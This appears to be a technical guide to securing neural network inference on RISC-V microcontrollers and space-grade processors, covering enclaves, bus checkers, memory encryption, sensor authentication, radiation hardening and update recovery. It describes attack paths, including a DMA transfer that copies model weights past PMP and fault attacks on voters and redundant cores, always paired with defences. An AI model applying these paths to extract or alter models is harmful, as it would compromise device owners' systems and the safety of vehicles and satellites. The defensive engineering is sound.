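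Keystone can keep a model secret on a hijacked device, but it cannot guarantee that the model will run. Its timer stops an enclave from keeping the core forever, but the operating system can still refuse to run the enclave, destroy it, or withhold the camera's pictures. Lee and colleagues explicitly allow such denial of service.

Because the example controller has no separate operating system, its machine-mode firmware can use a timer to give the inference task a fixed share of the core, whatever the communications task does. The firmware must also limit how often network messages can interrupt the core, or an attacker could use up that time by sending many of them. Running inference on a separate core also gives it its own processing time, but untrusted software may still slow it down by overloading shared memory.

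A timer outside the enclave should check that fresh labels keep arriving. If they stop, the device can switch to its fallback. The timer and the fallback must not depend on the software that may have caused the failure.

### Building and updating an enclave

An enclave usually uses a key derived from both the chip and the enclave's hash to encrypt the data it saves. This prevents other software from reading the data, but it also locks out the next version of the same enclave, because its hash is different. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with Keyfort, a set of additions to Keystone's monitor.

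The manufacturer compiles the Keyfort modules it needs into the monitor. The enclave's developer links a small library into the application, and a certificate gives the finished program a software identifier and a version number. An update then works as follows:

1. An authorised party announces the new version to the monitor.
2. The operating system loads the new enclave. The monitor measures it but does not let it run yet.
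3. The old enclave asks the monitor for a temporary key, encrypts its data and stops accepting input.
4. The monitor pauses the old enclave and starts the new one, which gets the same key and decrypts the data.
5. The new enclave confirms that it has the data. The monitor records the new version number, destroys the old enclave and lets the new one accept input.

If the update fails before the last step, the old enclave resumes. The two versions never process input at the same time, so their data cannot diverge. The monitor also rejects older versions and limits how many copies of an enclave can run.

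On a 1.5 GHz board, the service stopped for less than 10 milliseconds when the enclave had up to 16 KB of data to transfer, and for 2.9 seconds with 1 MB. Moving an enclave to another device stopped the service for up to 0.7 seconds with 16 KB and 3.7 seconds with 1 MB. Keyfort adds about 750 lines of trusted code. The tests did not include the code for setting up secure connections, which a product would also need to include and trust.

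If a classifier's weights come with the signed update, the enclave may only need to transfer settings and a few counters, which fit easily within 16 KB. A network that continues to learn on the device must also transfer its changed weights, because they exist nowhere else. Downtime grew in proportion to the amount of data, so 256 KB of weights would stop the service for roughly 0.7 seconds on the test board.

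Memory is a greater obstacle on the example controller. Keyfort keeps both enclaves loaded during an update, and two 256 KiB arenas would fill the SRAM. The controller would have to save the old enclave's data, release its arena and then start the new version. This lengthens the interruption, so a vehicle should update the enclave while parked.

The number of PMP entries also limits how many enclaves can run at once. Wilde and colleagues could run only three on their board, and an update temporarily needs an extra enclave. Keyfort records the latest version in a replay-protected area found in common flash-storage devices. The example controller has no such device, so it would have to store the version in its fuses or protected on-chip flash.

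## Protecting data that accelerators and peripherals can reach

PMP checks only its own core's memory accesses. A DMA engine or neural-network accelerator can therefore reach weights that PMP blocks a task from accessing, unless other hardware checks the device's reads and writes.

### How a DMA engine gets around PMP

The PMP table for the example controller keeps both tasks away from the DMA engine's registers. Developers may relax this restriction so that network packets can arrive without a firmware call each time. If they do, an attacker who takes over the communications task can program the engine to copy 64 KiB from 0x20040000, where the weights start, to 0x80030000, in the task's own data region. The core itself never loads from the weights, so PMP raises no fault, and four such transfers copy the whole model. The attacker could instead overwrite activations by setting the destination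 to an address in the arena.

Letting only the firmware access the registers closes this path, provided the firmware checks every address. Many engines read their instructions from a list in memory. The firmware should copy this list into its own memory before checking it, as an enclave does with a shared picture, and give the engine only the copy.

A neural accelerator is harder to control this way. It needs access to the weights, the input image and the arena, so any software that can command it may be able to reach them through it. RISC-V has two proposals for checking such accesses in hardware.

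### IOPMP checks the source of each access

IOPMP (input/output physical memory protection) is a checker on the bus. Each transaction carries a number that identifies its source, such as a device or one channel of a DMA engine. The checker uses this number to find the rules that apply. Suppose the example controller has an accelerator with source number 2, while the DMA channel for communications has number 1. When the accelerator reads a weight, the following happens:

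1. The accelerator sends a read for 0x20041234, labelled with source 2.
2. IOPMP looks up source 2 in a table that lists its memory domains, which are groups of rules.
3. It compares the address with the rules in those domains.
4. It finds a rule that allows reading the weights and passes the request on.

If the communications channel sends the same request, IOPMP finds no matching rule for source 1 and blocks it. IOPMP can then either report a bus error or return invalid data without an error. An accelerator should get the error, because otherwise it would use the invalid data as weights and produce a wrong label without warning.

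In its white paper on supervisor domains, RISC-V International says that firmware can use a single write to change which groups of IOPMP rules apply to a source, and can lock the rules against later changes. However, IOPMP does not specify how a chip assigns source numbers. If two tasks share a DMA engine that has only one source number, IOPMP cannot distinguish one task's transfers from the other's.

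### WorldGuard labels the software as well

WorldGuard, a proposal from the chip designer SiFive, divides a system into "worlds", each containing software, devices and memory. Every transaction carries a world identifier, and a checker in front of each memory or peripheral blocks transactions from worlds that may not use it. RISC-V International is standardising the idea as RISC-V Worlds. Products already use SiFive's version, and ProvenRun (2023) announced a TEE that uses it.

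Cunha, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *System-Level Isolation for Mixed-Criticality RISC-V SoCs*, describe the checker's rules. Each rule has an address range and two permission bits per world, one for reading and one for writing. On the example controller, world 0 could contain the firmware and the camera's DMA channel, world 1 the inference task and the accelerator, and world 2 the communications task and its DMA channel. The rules for data would then be:

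| Region | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | Permission value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | None | Read | None | 0x04 |
| Input picture | Write | Read | None | 0x06 |
| Arena | None | Read, write | None | 0x0C |
| Communications data | None | None | Read, write | 0x30 |
| Results | None | Read, write | Read | 0x1C |

When the firmware switches tasks, it also changes the world identifier for user mode. In the prototype from Cunha and colleagues' work on delegation, the DMA engine records the world identifier of the software that configures it and attaches that identifier to its transfers. A hijacked communications task could still start the copy described above, but the checker would reject it because the task runs in world 2, which cannot read the weights.

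How data is protected from accelerators and peripherals depends on the chip. *RISC-V Needs Secure 'Wheels'* (2024) explains that WorldGuard requires each platform to carry the world identifiers over the bus and check them. An engine with a permanently assigned world would use the same permissions for every task. Buyers should ask how each device gets its identifier and what happens if two tasks write to its registers in turn.

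### Comparing cost, failures and status

Cunha and colleagues built both checkers into a system with a 64-bit RISC-V core on a programmable chip. The World checker added two clock cycles to each access. IOPMP added at least three, plus one for each further memory domain it searched, so a match in the eighth domain added ten.

An accelerator that fetches the example's 250,000 weights four bytes at a time makes 62,500 reads. If each read waits for the one before, the World checker adds 1.25 milliseconds at 100 MHz, and IOPMP adds 1.9 to 6.3 milliseconds. If the accelerator fetches 64 bytes per request, the longest of these delays drops to 0.4 milliseconds. The average delay should matter little at 30 pictures a second, but a fixed delay makes it easier to prove that a control loop always meets its deadline.

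A World checker with 16 rules increased the area of this small system by about 15 per cent. A checker with two rules needed roughly half the resources of IOPMP, but the difference shrank as the number of rules grew.

| | IOPMP | RISC-V Worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies | Device or channel | Software context and device |
| Added delay | 3 cycles or more, depending on the rules | 2 cycles |
| Changes while running | Quick to change a source's rules | Designed for a fixed division at start-up |
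| Typical failure | Two tasks share one source number | A device carries the wrong world identifier |

Overlapping rules can cause another failure in a World checker. Unlike PMP entries, its rules have no order of priority, so any matching rule can grant access. If a developer adds a rule that lets world 2 read all of flash, the communications task can read the weights wherever that rule appears in the list.

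Worlds can also limit the firmware. A separate root of trust can set machine mode's world, configure the checkers and lock both, so that a firmware bug cannot change them. But the firmware still chooses the world for user mode, so an attacker who controls the firmware may be able to run their own code in the inference task's world.

Lin (2026) warns in *Add RISC-V Worlds ISA support to OpenSBI* that the proposed code does not check a configured world against the permitted list, so a mistake appears only as an exception at run time. After the processor wakes from sleep, the code also locks machine mode's identifier again without checking that it is correct.

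Neither standard appears to be final. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Vote Status* lists no vote to ratify either in 2026, up to late August, but does list a vote of 22 to 1 to give the IOPMP group another year. RISC-V International had planned to approve WorldGuard in October 2025, but its members were still reviewing Worlds in early 2026, according to its *RISC-V Tech Journal*. Cunha and colleagues described standardisation as ongoing in November 2026.

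Buyers should therefore ask which draft a chip follows, or what the vendor's own bus firewall checks. Larger processors with virtual memory can instead use an IOMMU, which translates and checks the addresses that devices use. RISC-V International's *RISC-V IOMMU Architecture Specification* (2026) is ratified. An IOMMU may have to look up its tables in memory, which makes access times less predictable.

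### Sharing an accelerator between tasks

An accelerator may still hold one task's weights, activations and commands when another task starts using it. It also keeps working after the core has moved on to other software. Suppose the example's accelerator has 32 KiB of local memory, and the inference task shares it with an application that a customer has installed. To hand it over safely, the firmware has to:

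1. Stop the outgoing task from sending new commands.
2. Finish or cancel the commands in the queue.
3. Wait until all memory transfers have ended.
4. Clear the local memory, partial sums and registers, including stored addresses.
5. Change the accelerator's world identifier or IOPMP rules.
6. Give the incoming task access to the accelerator.

The order matters because a command left in the queue after step 5 could run with the new owner's permissions, and the customer's application could use such a command to read the weights. The firmware has to clear the accelerator on handovers in both directions, since the application might leave behind a setting that changes the network's answers.

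Clearing 32 KiB at four bytes per cycle takes 8,192 cycles, or 82 microseconds at 100 MHz. At 30 frames a second, two handovers per frame would use about 0.5 per cent of each frame's time, plus any wait for unfinished work. The firmware also needs a time limit and a way to reset the accelerator, or the application could block it with an endless job.

Giving each task its own command queue avoids some of this work if the hardware labels every command with the world of the task that sent it. The tasks still share the local memory, so the firmware or the accelerator has to clear it between jobs.

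Cunha and colleagues tested a way to hand over a device without calling the firmware each time. They gave every rule in a World checker an owner. The owner can change its rule, but can extend it into another owner's memory only if it already owns a rule that covers the whole new range. Many existing microcontrollers restrict who may change a rule but not what the new rule may allow.

In their test, a validation program took a 16 KiB buffer and a hash accelerator from a communications task, so that it could check a software update:

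| Who changes the rules | Average time | At 100 MHz |
|---|---|---|
| Validation program | 876 cycles | 9 µs |
| Hypervisor, on the program's behalf | 8,381 cycles | 84 µs |
| Firmware, called through the hypervisor | 16,304 cycles | 163 µs |

With eight rules, the ownership checks added 7.1 per cent to the checker's logic and did not slow normal accesses. The times cover only the rule changes, so a neural accelerator would need extra time for clearing. Two handovers by even the slowest method would take only about 1 per cent of the time between pictures. The example controller can therefore leave handovers to its firmware, which should also be faster than going through a hypervisor because the path is shorter.

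### Clearing vector registers

Vector registers pose a similar problem inside the core. RISC-V's V extension has 32 of them. If each is 128 bits wide, they hold 512 bytes of weights or activations when the inference task stops. PMP checks the core's vector loads and stores, but it does not protect values already in registers.

A two-bit field called VS in the mstatus register lets the firmware turn the vector unit off. Any vector instruction then causes an exception. This allows two safe ways to switch tasks:

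- **Save and clear.** The firmware stores the registers and vector settings in its own memory, clears them, and restores them when the inference task resumes. If inference has finished, clearing is enough.
- **Turn the unit off.** The firmware leaves the values in place but sets VS to off. If another task tries to use vectors, the exception handler saves and clears the registers before turning the unit on for that task.

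The second method suits short interrupts, because most interrupt handlers do not use vectors. Saving 512 bytes over a 32-bit connection to memory takes at least 128 cycles, and restoring them takes at least another 128.

Clearing the 32 vector registers is quick because it takes only four instructions, each writing zeros to a group of eight. The firmware must first set the vector length to its maximum, because the previous task's shorter setting might leave old contents in part of each group.

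VS may not control the registers that a custom neural-network extension adds. If the vendor provides no way to disable them, the firmware has to save and clear them at every task switch. According to RISC-V International's journal, a common method for saving and restoring such registers reached its first draft in December 2025.

### Encrypting models and activations in external memory

Bus checkers work inside the chip, so they cannot stop someone who taps or replaces an external memory chip. Protection against such an attacker has three parts.

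The first is encryption. Shrivastava and Sarangi (2022), in *Seculator*, describe counter mode, which uses a secret key, the block's address and a counter to generate a pad of apparently random bits:

pad = AES(key, address and counter)

stored block = data XOR pad

XOR flips each data bit where the pad has a 1. To read the block, the chip generates the same pad and applies XOR again. The counter must change at every write, because if two versions of a block were encrypted with the same pad, an attacker could XOR them to cancel out the pad and see which bits differ.

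The second part is an integrity tag, a short code that the chip computes from the data, address and counter using a secret key. If someone changes the block, the tag no longer matches. The third part is replay protection, which stops an attacker from restoring an old block together with its old, valid tag. On a vehicle, such an attack could restore activations from an earlier image of an empty road.

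| Attack | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Reading the weights from the wires | Encryption |
| Changing a stored value | An integrity tag |
| Swapping two blocks | A tag that covers the address |
| Restoring an old block and its tag | A counter that the attacker cannot reset |

A general-purpose processor cannot predict which block a program will write next, so it needs a counter for every block. With 64-byte blocks and 8-byte tags, an 8 MiB memory needs 1 MiB for tags. In the scheme that Shrivastava and Sarangi describe, the counters would take another 112 KiB. Storing the counters off-chip saves SRAM but requires a Merkle tree to protect them, which adds memory accesses.

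Neural networks are more predictable. The weights stay the same until the next update, so one version number can cover all of them. Each layer also writes its activations in a known order. Suppose a layer's output consists of two tiles, each small enough for on-chip memory, and the accelerator adds contributions from three groups of inputs. It writes the tiles with versions 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, and reads back versions 1, 1, 2, 2 to add the later contributions. A small circuit can generate this sequence, so the chip does not have to store the version numbers. The full counter must also change between inferences, or the second inference would reuse the pads of the first.

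Seculator uses such a circuit. It also uses one tag per layer instead of one per block, which works because the next layer normally reads all of the previous layer's output. TNPU, an older design, keeps its version numbers in a table in protected memory and checks a tag for every block. GuardNN, from the same period, uses software on the main processor to manage the version numbers.

| Design | Version numbers | Integrity tags | Slowdown |
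|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose scheme | Counter for each block | Each block | 32% |
| TNPU | Table in protected memory | Each block, with a cache | 22% |
| GuardNN | Managed by software | Each block, without a cache | 44% |
| Seculator | Generated by a circuit | Each layer | About 5–10% |

Shrivastava and Sarangi obtained these figures from simulations, including those for the two rival designs. The last figure in the table is an estimate based on their reported result that Seculator was 16 per cent faster than its closest competitor. The simulated accelerator had 1,024 computing units and ran networks of 4.2 to 143 million parameters at 2.75 GHz, so the percentages may be quite different on a microcontroller.

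Checking a whole layer at once also delays detection. The accelerator may have processed altered data before the tag check fails, so it should withhold the final label until every check has passed.

Newer designs do not always protect more. *Tessera*, from 2026, encrypts weights but does not detect tampering. According to Shrivastava and Sarangi, Intel dropped hardware integrity and replay protection when it raised the limit on protected memory from 256 MB to 512 GB. RISC-V International leaves memory encryption to each platform, so a buyer should ask for encryption, integrity protection and replay protection by name.

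The example controller avoids this overhead by keeping its weights and activations on the chip. If only the weights were stored off the chip, encryption and the signed list of block digests would be enough to protect them. The digests match a single version of the model, so a block from an older version would fail the check.

### Protecting the sensor data

A genuine model in protected memory still gives the wrong answer if an attacker replaces its input. On the example controller, an unchecked DMA engine could write a false picture to the input buffer at 0x80010000. Attackers can also interfere with the sensor itself. *SensorGuard-RV* (Noori and Shepherd, 2026) cites an attack called ConfuSense, which injected commands on a drone's sensor bus to change the sensors' operating modes and sampling rates.

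Noori and Shepherd protect readings from an accelerometer, which measures acceleration, until they reach a processor register. Their system works as follows:

1. Trusted firmware configures the sensor, then hands it to a fixed hardware controller until the next reset. Other software can no longer configure or read the sensor directly.
2. The controller reads two axes, four bytes in total, and encrypts them with Ascon, a cipher designed for small devices. It adds a sequence number and a 16-byte tag, which makes a 24-byte packet.
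3. Ordinary software copies the packet through memory. It can delay or delete the packet but cannot read or forge the measurement.
4. A new processor instruction checks the tag and rejects any sequence number that is not higher than the last one it accepted. It releases the measurement only if both checks pass.

A random value chosen at each start-up invalidates packets from before a reset. If a check fails, the instruction returns zero. Zero can also be a genuine reading, so the program has to check a separate status value before using the result.

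The prototype used a small 32-bit RISC-V core on a programmable chip at 100 MHz:

| Measurement | Ordinary sensor access | SensorGuard-RV |
|---|---|---|
| Readings per second, maximum | 18,057 | 19,015 |
| Logic elements | 1,954 | 5,104 |
| Registers | 1,517 | 3,751 |
| Estimated power | 118 mW | 368 mW |

A protected reading took 5,191 cycles, or 52 microseconds. Communication with the sensor took 4,901 of those cycles, and the two cipher engines together took only 30. The protected version was slightly faster overall than the unprotected one, probably because a hardware controller replaced the software that had handled each byte. The extra power is a greater concern for a battery-powered device, although the figure is a design tool's estimate, not a measurement on the board. The cipher engines account for about 95 per cent of the added logic, so a smaller cipher circuit would reduce the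 overhead considerably.

The current design does not suit a camera. The example's 96 × 96 colour picture has 27,648 bytes and would need 6,912 packets. Copying and checking each packet takes 272 cycles, so the whole picture would take 19 milliseconds, more than half the time between pictures at 30 frames a second. The packets would also use six times as much memory as the picture. A camera controller should instead compute one tag for a whole picture, which would require larger packets and a different way of delivering the data.

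On the example controller, a bus checker is a simpler first step. It can let only the camera's DMA channel write to the input buffer, while the firmware keeps control of the camera's settings. The system must still trust the camera driver, but the communications task can't replace pictures. SensorGuard-RV needs similar protection after it releases a reading, and Noori and Shepherd recommend IOPMP to block DMA engines from accessing the program's data.

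Neither method detects a false scene in front of a genuine sensor. If someone puts a printed road sign in view, the camera delivers an authentic picture of it. A vehicle can compare the result with a map or another sensor and slow down when they do not match.

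## Choosing and configuring a space-grade processor

Radiation can flip bits in model weights, cryptographic keys and memory access rules, so a satellite operator needs a processor that corrects these errors. A processor that corrects them well may still offer little protection against an attacker.

### How radiation damages a processor

Total ionizing dose damages a chip gradually, as radiation leaves electric charge trapped in the chip's insulating layers until transistors leak or switch too slowly. Chip makers rate a part's tolerance in krad, where 1 krad equals 10 joules of absorbed energy per kilogram. On an orbit that delivers 5 krad a year, a chip rated for 100 krad reaches its limit after 20 years.

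Latch-up happens suddenly, when one particle opens an unintended path between the power supply and ground. A large current then flows until something cuts the power, and it can destroy the chip. Manufacturers give a latch-up threshold in MeV·cm²/mg, a measure of how much energy a particle deposits along its path. Particles that can exceed a higher threshold are rarer. A current-limiting switch on the circuit board can cut the power before the chip is destroyed, but the controller then has to boot again.

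A single-event upset flips a bit without damaging the circuit, so writing the correct value back repairs the error. *Hybrid Modular Redundancy* (Rogenmoser, Tortorella et al.) cites a rate of about one error per ten million bits per day for chips with 65-nanometre features, though the rate varies with the orbit.

If the example controller copied its weights into SRAM, they would occupy 2,097,152 bits, and one of those bits would flip about every five days. Flash cells resist upsets much better than SRAM cells, which is a good reason to leave the weights in flash. The controller's ten PMP rules take up only 400 bits, so a flip there would occur about once every 68 years on one satellite, or once every eight months across a fleet of 100.

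### One flipped bit in a weight, an instruction and a PMP rule

| Place | Change | Effect | Lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, lowest bit | 3 → 2 | Usually none | Firmware repairs the weight |
| Weight, top bit | 3 → −125 | Some wrong labels, no fault | Firmware repairs the weight |
| Arithmetic instruction | add → subtract | Wrong labels for most pictures, no fault | Firmware repairs the code |
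| Branch instruction | "if equal" → "if not equal" | A check gives the opposite answer | Firmware repairs the code |
| PMP permission | 0x18 → 0x19 | Communications task can read the weights, no fault | Next task switch |
| PMP lock bit | 0x18 → 0x98 | Inference task can't read the weights | Reset |
| PMP address | 0x08017FFF → 0x0801FFFF | Both tasks fault | Firmware rewrites the register |

Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes its value by 128. If the network multiplies that weight by an activation of 50, the sum is off by 6,400. Every image that produces a similar activation will cause a similar error.

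A bit flip in an instruction usually does more harm than one in a weight, because the inference code runs the same few instructions for every weight. In RISC-V, `add a0,a0,a1` is 0x00B50533 and `sub a0,a0,a1` is 0x40B50533, so flipping one bit turns the addition into a subtraction. If that instruction adds up the products in a layer, the whole layer is wrong. Many other flips cause an exception by producing an illegal instruction or a wild jump. The subtraction raises no exception, but classifying a stored picture with a known label would catch it. That test would probably miss a single bad weight.

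The PMP flips are the only ones that affect security directly, and some of them fail safely. The changed address in the last row makes the weights rule four times as large, so it covers the code of both tasks. This rule comes before the code rules in the table and does not allow execution, so each task faults at once. The flipped lock bit makes the core ignore the firmware's next write to the rule, and the inference task stays locked out until a reset.

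The firmware on this controller rewrites the permission bits at every task switch, which corrects any errors in them. It never rewrites the address registers after start-up, although doing so once a second would add almost no overhead. The firmware can't rewrite its own locked rules, but it can compare them with a stored copy and reset the chip if they differ.

### Error-correcting memory and scrubbing

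A common code adds seven check bits to each 32-bit word. Each check bit records whether a particular group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. When the hardware reads the word, it repeats the checks. A single flipped bit makes an odd number of checks fail, in a pattern unique to that bit, so the hardware can flip it back. If two bits flip, an even number of checks fail, and the hardware can detect the error but not locate it. The example's 512 KiB of SRAM would need 112 KiB of check bits.

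The memory corrects a flipped bit only when the word containing it is read. A fallback copy of the weights may go unread for years, long enough for a second bit in the same word to flip. At the rate above, 256 KiB of SRAM left unread for five years would accumulate one or two words with double errors. A scrubber is a small circuit that reads through all of memory and corrects the errors it finds. Scrubbing once a day reduces the chance of any double error in five years to about one in a thousand. This estimate excludes double errors caused by a single particle flipping two neighbouring cells, which designers try to prevent by placing the bits of each word apart.

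### Lockstep and triple redundancy

Error-correcting codes suit stored data, but a processor core changes its data constantly, so designers replicate the core instead. Comparing the outputs of two cores running in lockstep can reveal an error but not which core made it. With three cores, a circuit called a voter passes on the majority output.

*Hybrid Modular Redundancy* describes a cluster of 12 RISC-V cores that software can run separately, in pairs or in groups of three:

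| Mode | Matrix multiplication, million operations per second | What happens after an error |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1,165 | Nothing, unless a watchdog timer notices a stalled core |
| Pairs | 617 | Restart the program, or recover in 24 cycles with extra hardware |
| Threes | 414 | Recover in 363 cycles, or 24 with extra hardware |

The basic version adds 1.3 per cent to the cluster's area, and the fast-recovery hardware brings the total to about 9.4 per cent. These figures are low because the cluster already had its 12 cores. The main drawback is slower processing while the cores are grouped, but software can choose when to group them. Entering a triple-redundant section takes about 400 cycles, so a satellite could run most layers on separate cores and then group the cores for the final decision and the commands that follow from it. An error in an unprotected layer could still make the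 label wrong, which may be acceptable for sorting pictures but not for steering.

Rogenmoser and colleagues simulated 7,717 runs in triple mode, flipping one register bit in each. Every run finished correctly. Only 12 per cent of the flips needed a recovery, and the rest had no effect. The design assumes that memory is reliable, so the memory also needs error correction.

A real chip with both is the subject of Rogenmoser, Wiese and colleagues (2024), in *Trikarenos*. Trikarenos has three Ibex cores in lockstep and 256 KiB of error-correcting, scrubbed SRAM, made in an ordinary commercial 28-nanometre process. The researchers ran it in two particle beams:

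| Result | Neutrons, as at ground level | Protons, as in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Memory flips, all corrected | 18,786 | 8,249 |
| Core errors, all corrected | 13 | 11 |
| Crashes | 0 | 1 |

The tests produced no wrong results and no latch-ups. The chip absorbed about 177 krad from the protons without measurable damage, so for this process upsets are a harder problem than total dose. The neutron result implies an average of at least 1.06 million years between failures at ground level in New York, or at most about one failure a year in a million cars that run all the time.

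The one crash appears to have come from the debug module, which has no protection. The module was also vulnerable in simulation, where 904 of 100,000 random bit flips in the chip's registers caused a failure. Of those 904 failures, 661 came from flips in the interconnect (the wiring and logic between the cores and memory) and 165 from flips in the debug module. None of the 34,524 flips inside the cores caused a failure.

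### Protecting the voters and checkers

Voters and error-correction circuits can suffer faults too. Rogenmoser, Sauter and colleagues (2026), in *Who Checks the Checker?*, added protection step by step to croc, a small open-source RISC-V microcontroller, and simulated 100,000 faults for each version and type of fault:

| Protection | Area | Failures after a flipped register bit | Failures after a fault in a logic gate |
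|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00× | 12.28% | 4.70% |
| Error-correcting memory | 1.22× | 11.63% | 4.31% |
| Plus three cores | 1.66× | 1.86% | 0.75% |
| Plus protected interconnect | 2.05× | – | – |
| Plus triplicated peripherals | 2.71× | None found | 0.12% |
| Everything triplicated | 3.48× | None found | 0.12% |

The register column excludes bit flips in the SRAM, which holds over 90 per cent of croc's stored bits. With those flips included, error correction alone reduced failures from 12.54 to 0.35 per cent, so it is the best protection to add first. Full protection also lowered the maximum clock rate from 112 to 62 MHz.

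When cores and memory were protected separately, 16.33 per cent of faults injected at the outputs of the voters and decoders caused a failure. The improved design makes the two kinds of protection overlap. Each core encodes its own output before the vote, so the words reaching the voter already contain check bits. The error-correcting code later repairs a bit flipped by the voter, and if one core's encoder fails, the other two cores outvote it. Failures dropped to 0.26 per cent, all from a single status signal that the rest of the chip did not use.

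This is convincing evidence for one random fault at a time in a very small chip. The simulation could not fully account for clock buffers, which a particle or an attacker can also disturb. A buyer should ask whether the voters, interconnect and debug module have protection, because a chip sold as having "triple-redundant cores" may leave those parts unprotected.

### Why redundancy does not stop an attacker

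Redundancy works because two particles are very unlikely to cause the same error in two places at nearly the same time. An attacker with physical access can instead target the voter, or disturb a clock that all three cores share and so repeat the fault in each. Three flips in one word can also get past an error-correcting code, since the pattern of failed checks may look like a single flip somewhere else.

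A software attack is easier still because lockstepped cores receive the same input, so they all run the attacker's code and their outputs match. *Providing Secure Boot of Obfuscated Opcodes for CyberShield* (Perkins, 2025), a Montana State University thesis, demonstrated this on a radiation-tolerant RISC-V design with four redundant cores. An overlong message overwrote a return address, and all four cores jumped to the attacker's chosen location.

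CyberShield detects injected code by giving each core different instruction codes. Before start-up, a separate loader changes the codes for three of the four cores, and each core's decoder expects its own version. Injected code reaches every core in the same version, so a circuit called an anti-voter stops the cores when it sees identical instruction codes. CyberShield detected the test attack, which the same design without altered codes failed to detect.

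The defence covers only a narrow range of attacks. The anti-voter would not detect an attacker who strings together pieces of the program's own code, because each core already has those instructions in the right version. Replacing the weights would not trigger it either. Stopping all four cores also stops the satellite from functioning, and Perkins leaves automatic recovery to future work. PMP rules that forbid execution from data memory would block the tested attack with less overhead.

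CyberShield's secure boot decrypts the program with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the program, but the thesis describes no signature check. An attacker who can write to the flash chip could therefore flip chosen bits of an instruction. Each new program also needs its own pad.

Some radiation measures also help with security. Error-correcting memory repairs a single flipped bit whether radiation or an attacker caused it, unless the attacker changed the bit with an ordinary write. Isolating the debug module removes both a cause of crashes and a way in for attackers. Error counters can show that faults cluster in one component, although radiation also struck the counters on Trikarenos and made some of their values jump.

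### PIC64-HPSC, PolarFire SoC and NOEL-V

The PIC64-HPSC is a 64-bit processor for running Linux and large neural networks. Microchip developed it for the High Performance Spaceflight Computing project at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Microchip's RT PolarFire SoC combines five RISC-V cores with programmable logic. NOEL-V is a processor core that Frontgrade Gaisler supplies to chip designers, so most of its protection depends on the chip around it.

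The entries for the first two chips come from their maker, Microchip, mainly from its June 2024 product sheet, *PIC64-HPSC Series*, and its *Radiation Tolerant PolarFire SoC FPGA Product Overview*.

| | PIC64-HPSC | RT PolarFire SoC | NOEL-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total dose | 100 krad (hardened version) or 50 krad (tolerant version) | 100 krad | Depends on the chip |
| Latch-up threshold, MeV·cm²/mg | 78 or 42 | 75 for some pins, 37 listed elsewhere | Depends on the chip |
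| Machine-learning hardware | Eight cores with 512-bit vectors; up to 2 trillion 8-bit operations per second | Designers can build an accelerator in the programmable logic | Depends on the chip |
| Root of trust and secure boot | Separate secure controller; ECDSA and ML-DSA signatures | Built-in secure boot | Chip designer must provide them |
| Isolation | WorldGuard with up to 32 domains | PMP | PMP, if the designer includes it |
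| Redundancy | Optional lockstep in pairs; error-correcting external memory | Programmable logic keeps its configuration despite upsets | Often hardened manufacturing and error-correcting codes |
| Evidence from outside the vendor | JPL tests under way | None cited here | None cited here |

JPL began testing the PIC64-HPSC in February 2026. According to JPL's *Hello Universe* (2026), the tests cover radiation, temperature and shock, and the processor was working as designed in May. Early signs suggested 500 times the performance of current radiation-hardened chips, compared with a design goal of up to 100 times. NASA had not yet certified it for flight. EconoTimes' *Microchip Reports 200-krad TID Result for Spaceflight Processor* reports that in October NASA's project page still gave no date for completing qualification.

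The same article covers Microchip's newest results, including tests up to 200 krad. Microchip has not explained how these tests relate to the 100 krad rating, so designers should plan for 100 krad. Microchip also reported no uncorrected errors so far in the system controller, a ninth core that supervises the others, but this result does not cover the eight cores that would run a neural network.

The main gap in vendors' documents is the upset rate, which is how often radiation flips bits. Rogenmoser and colleagues complain that makers of space processors, including Gaisler, usually publish dose and latch-up figures but not upset rates. The PIC64-HPSC sheet also omits them. Microchip's *Radiation and Reliability Data* lists a report on proton and heavy-ion tests of the RT PolarFire SoC's processor subsystem, which makes this chip easier to assess today.

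Buyers should also check the evidence behind security claims. Microchip's *PIC64* page, from 2025, advertises measured boot with attestation, tamper sensors, and key storage based on a physically unclonable function (PUF). *PIC64 Enabling a New Era of Mission Critical Computing* adds memory encryption and resistance to power analysis. Neither document gives test results for these features. Buyers should ask for radiation dose tests that show whether keys can still be recovered from the PUF. Microchip lists such a report for RT PolarFire's programmable logic.

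A buyer also has to turn the protections on. Lockstep on the PIC64-HPSC is optional, and pairing all eight cores would roughly halve inference speed. Before launch, the board designer has to choose between a 72-bit external memory connection, which corrects single-bit errors, and an 80-bit one, which keeps working if a whole memory chip fails. Engineering models have no radiation rating, so they should be used only on the ground.

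For a satellite that launches soon and runs a small classifier, the RT PolarFire SoC is the safer choice. The PIC64-HPSC makes sense for a later mission with much larger neural networks, if it passes qualification. NOEL-V suits an organisation designing its own chip that can pay for its own radiation tests.

### Sending updates over a slow link

If the example controller receives data at 9,600 bits per second and its satellite is in view for ten minutes per pass, uploading a new set of weights takes 3.6 minutes. Replacing all 2 MiB of flash takes 29 minutes, which requires three passes. An ML-DSA-65 signature adds 2.8 seconds to an upload, and the largest SLH-DSA signature would add 42 seconds.

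The signed list of block digests makes interruptions harmless:

1. The ground station sends the manifest and the list first. The controller verifies the signature and version before it accepts anything else, so an attacker can't fill the flash with junk.
2. The station sends the weights in 4 KiB blocks, each of which takes 3.4 seconds. The controller hashes each block and stores it in the unused slot if the digest matches.
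3. At the next pass, the controller reports which blocks are missing, and the station sends only those.
4. The controller tries the new model on stored pictures and sends the labels to the ground.
5. Operators confirm the update. If no confirmation arrives by a deadline, the controller returns to the old model by itself.

Retraining usually changes most of a network's weights, so sending only the differences saves little. If the owner retrains just the last layer, the changes fit in 1 KiB and arrive in about a second.

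Writing to flash in orbit adds a radiation risk because the programming circuits use higher voltages. In a 2025 release, Microchip advertised its RTPF500ZT chip as more robust during in-flight programming than its predecessor. An operator should therefore look for test results for the exact part, and avoid programming during solar storms or in regions of high radiation.

### Recovering from a bad image

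A bad software image in orbit may still run but no longer receive radio commands. The controller therefore needs a timer that only an authenticated command from the ground can restart. If no such command arrives for several days, the timer runs out and the controller starts the minimal fallback program. The timer has to be independent of the new software, which might otherwise restart it by mistake.

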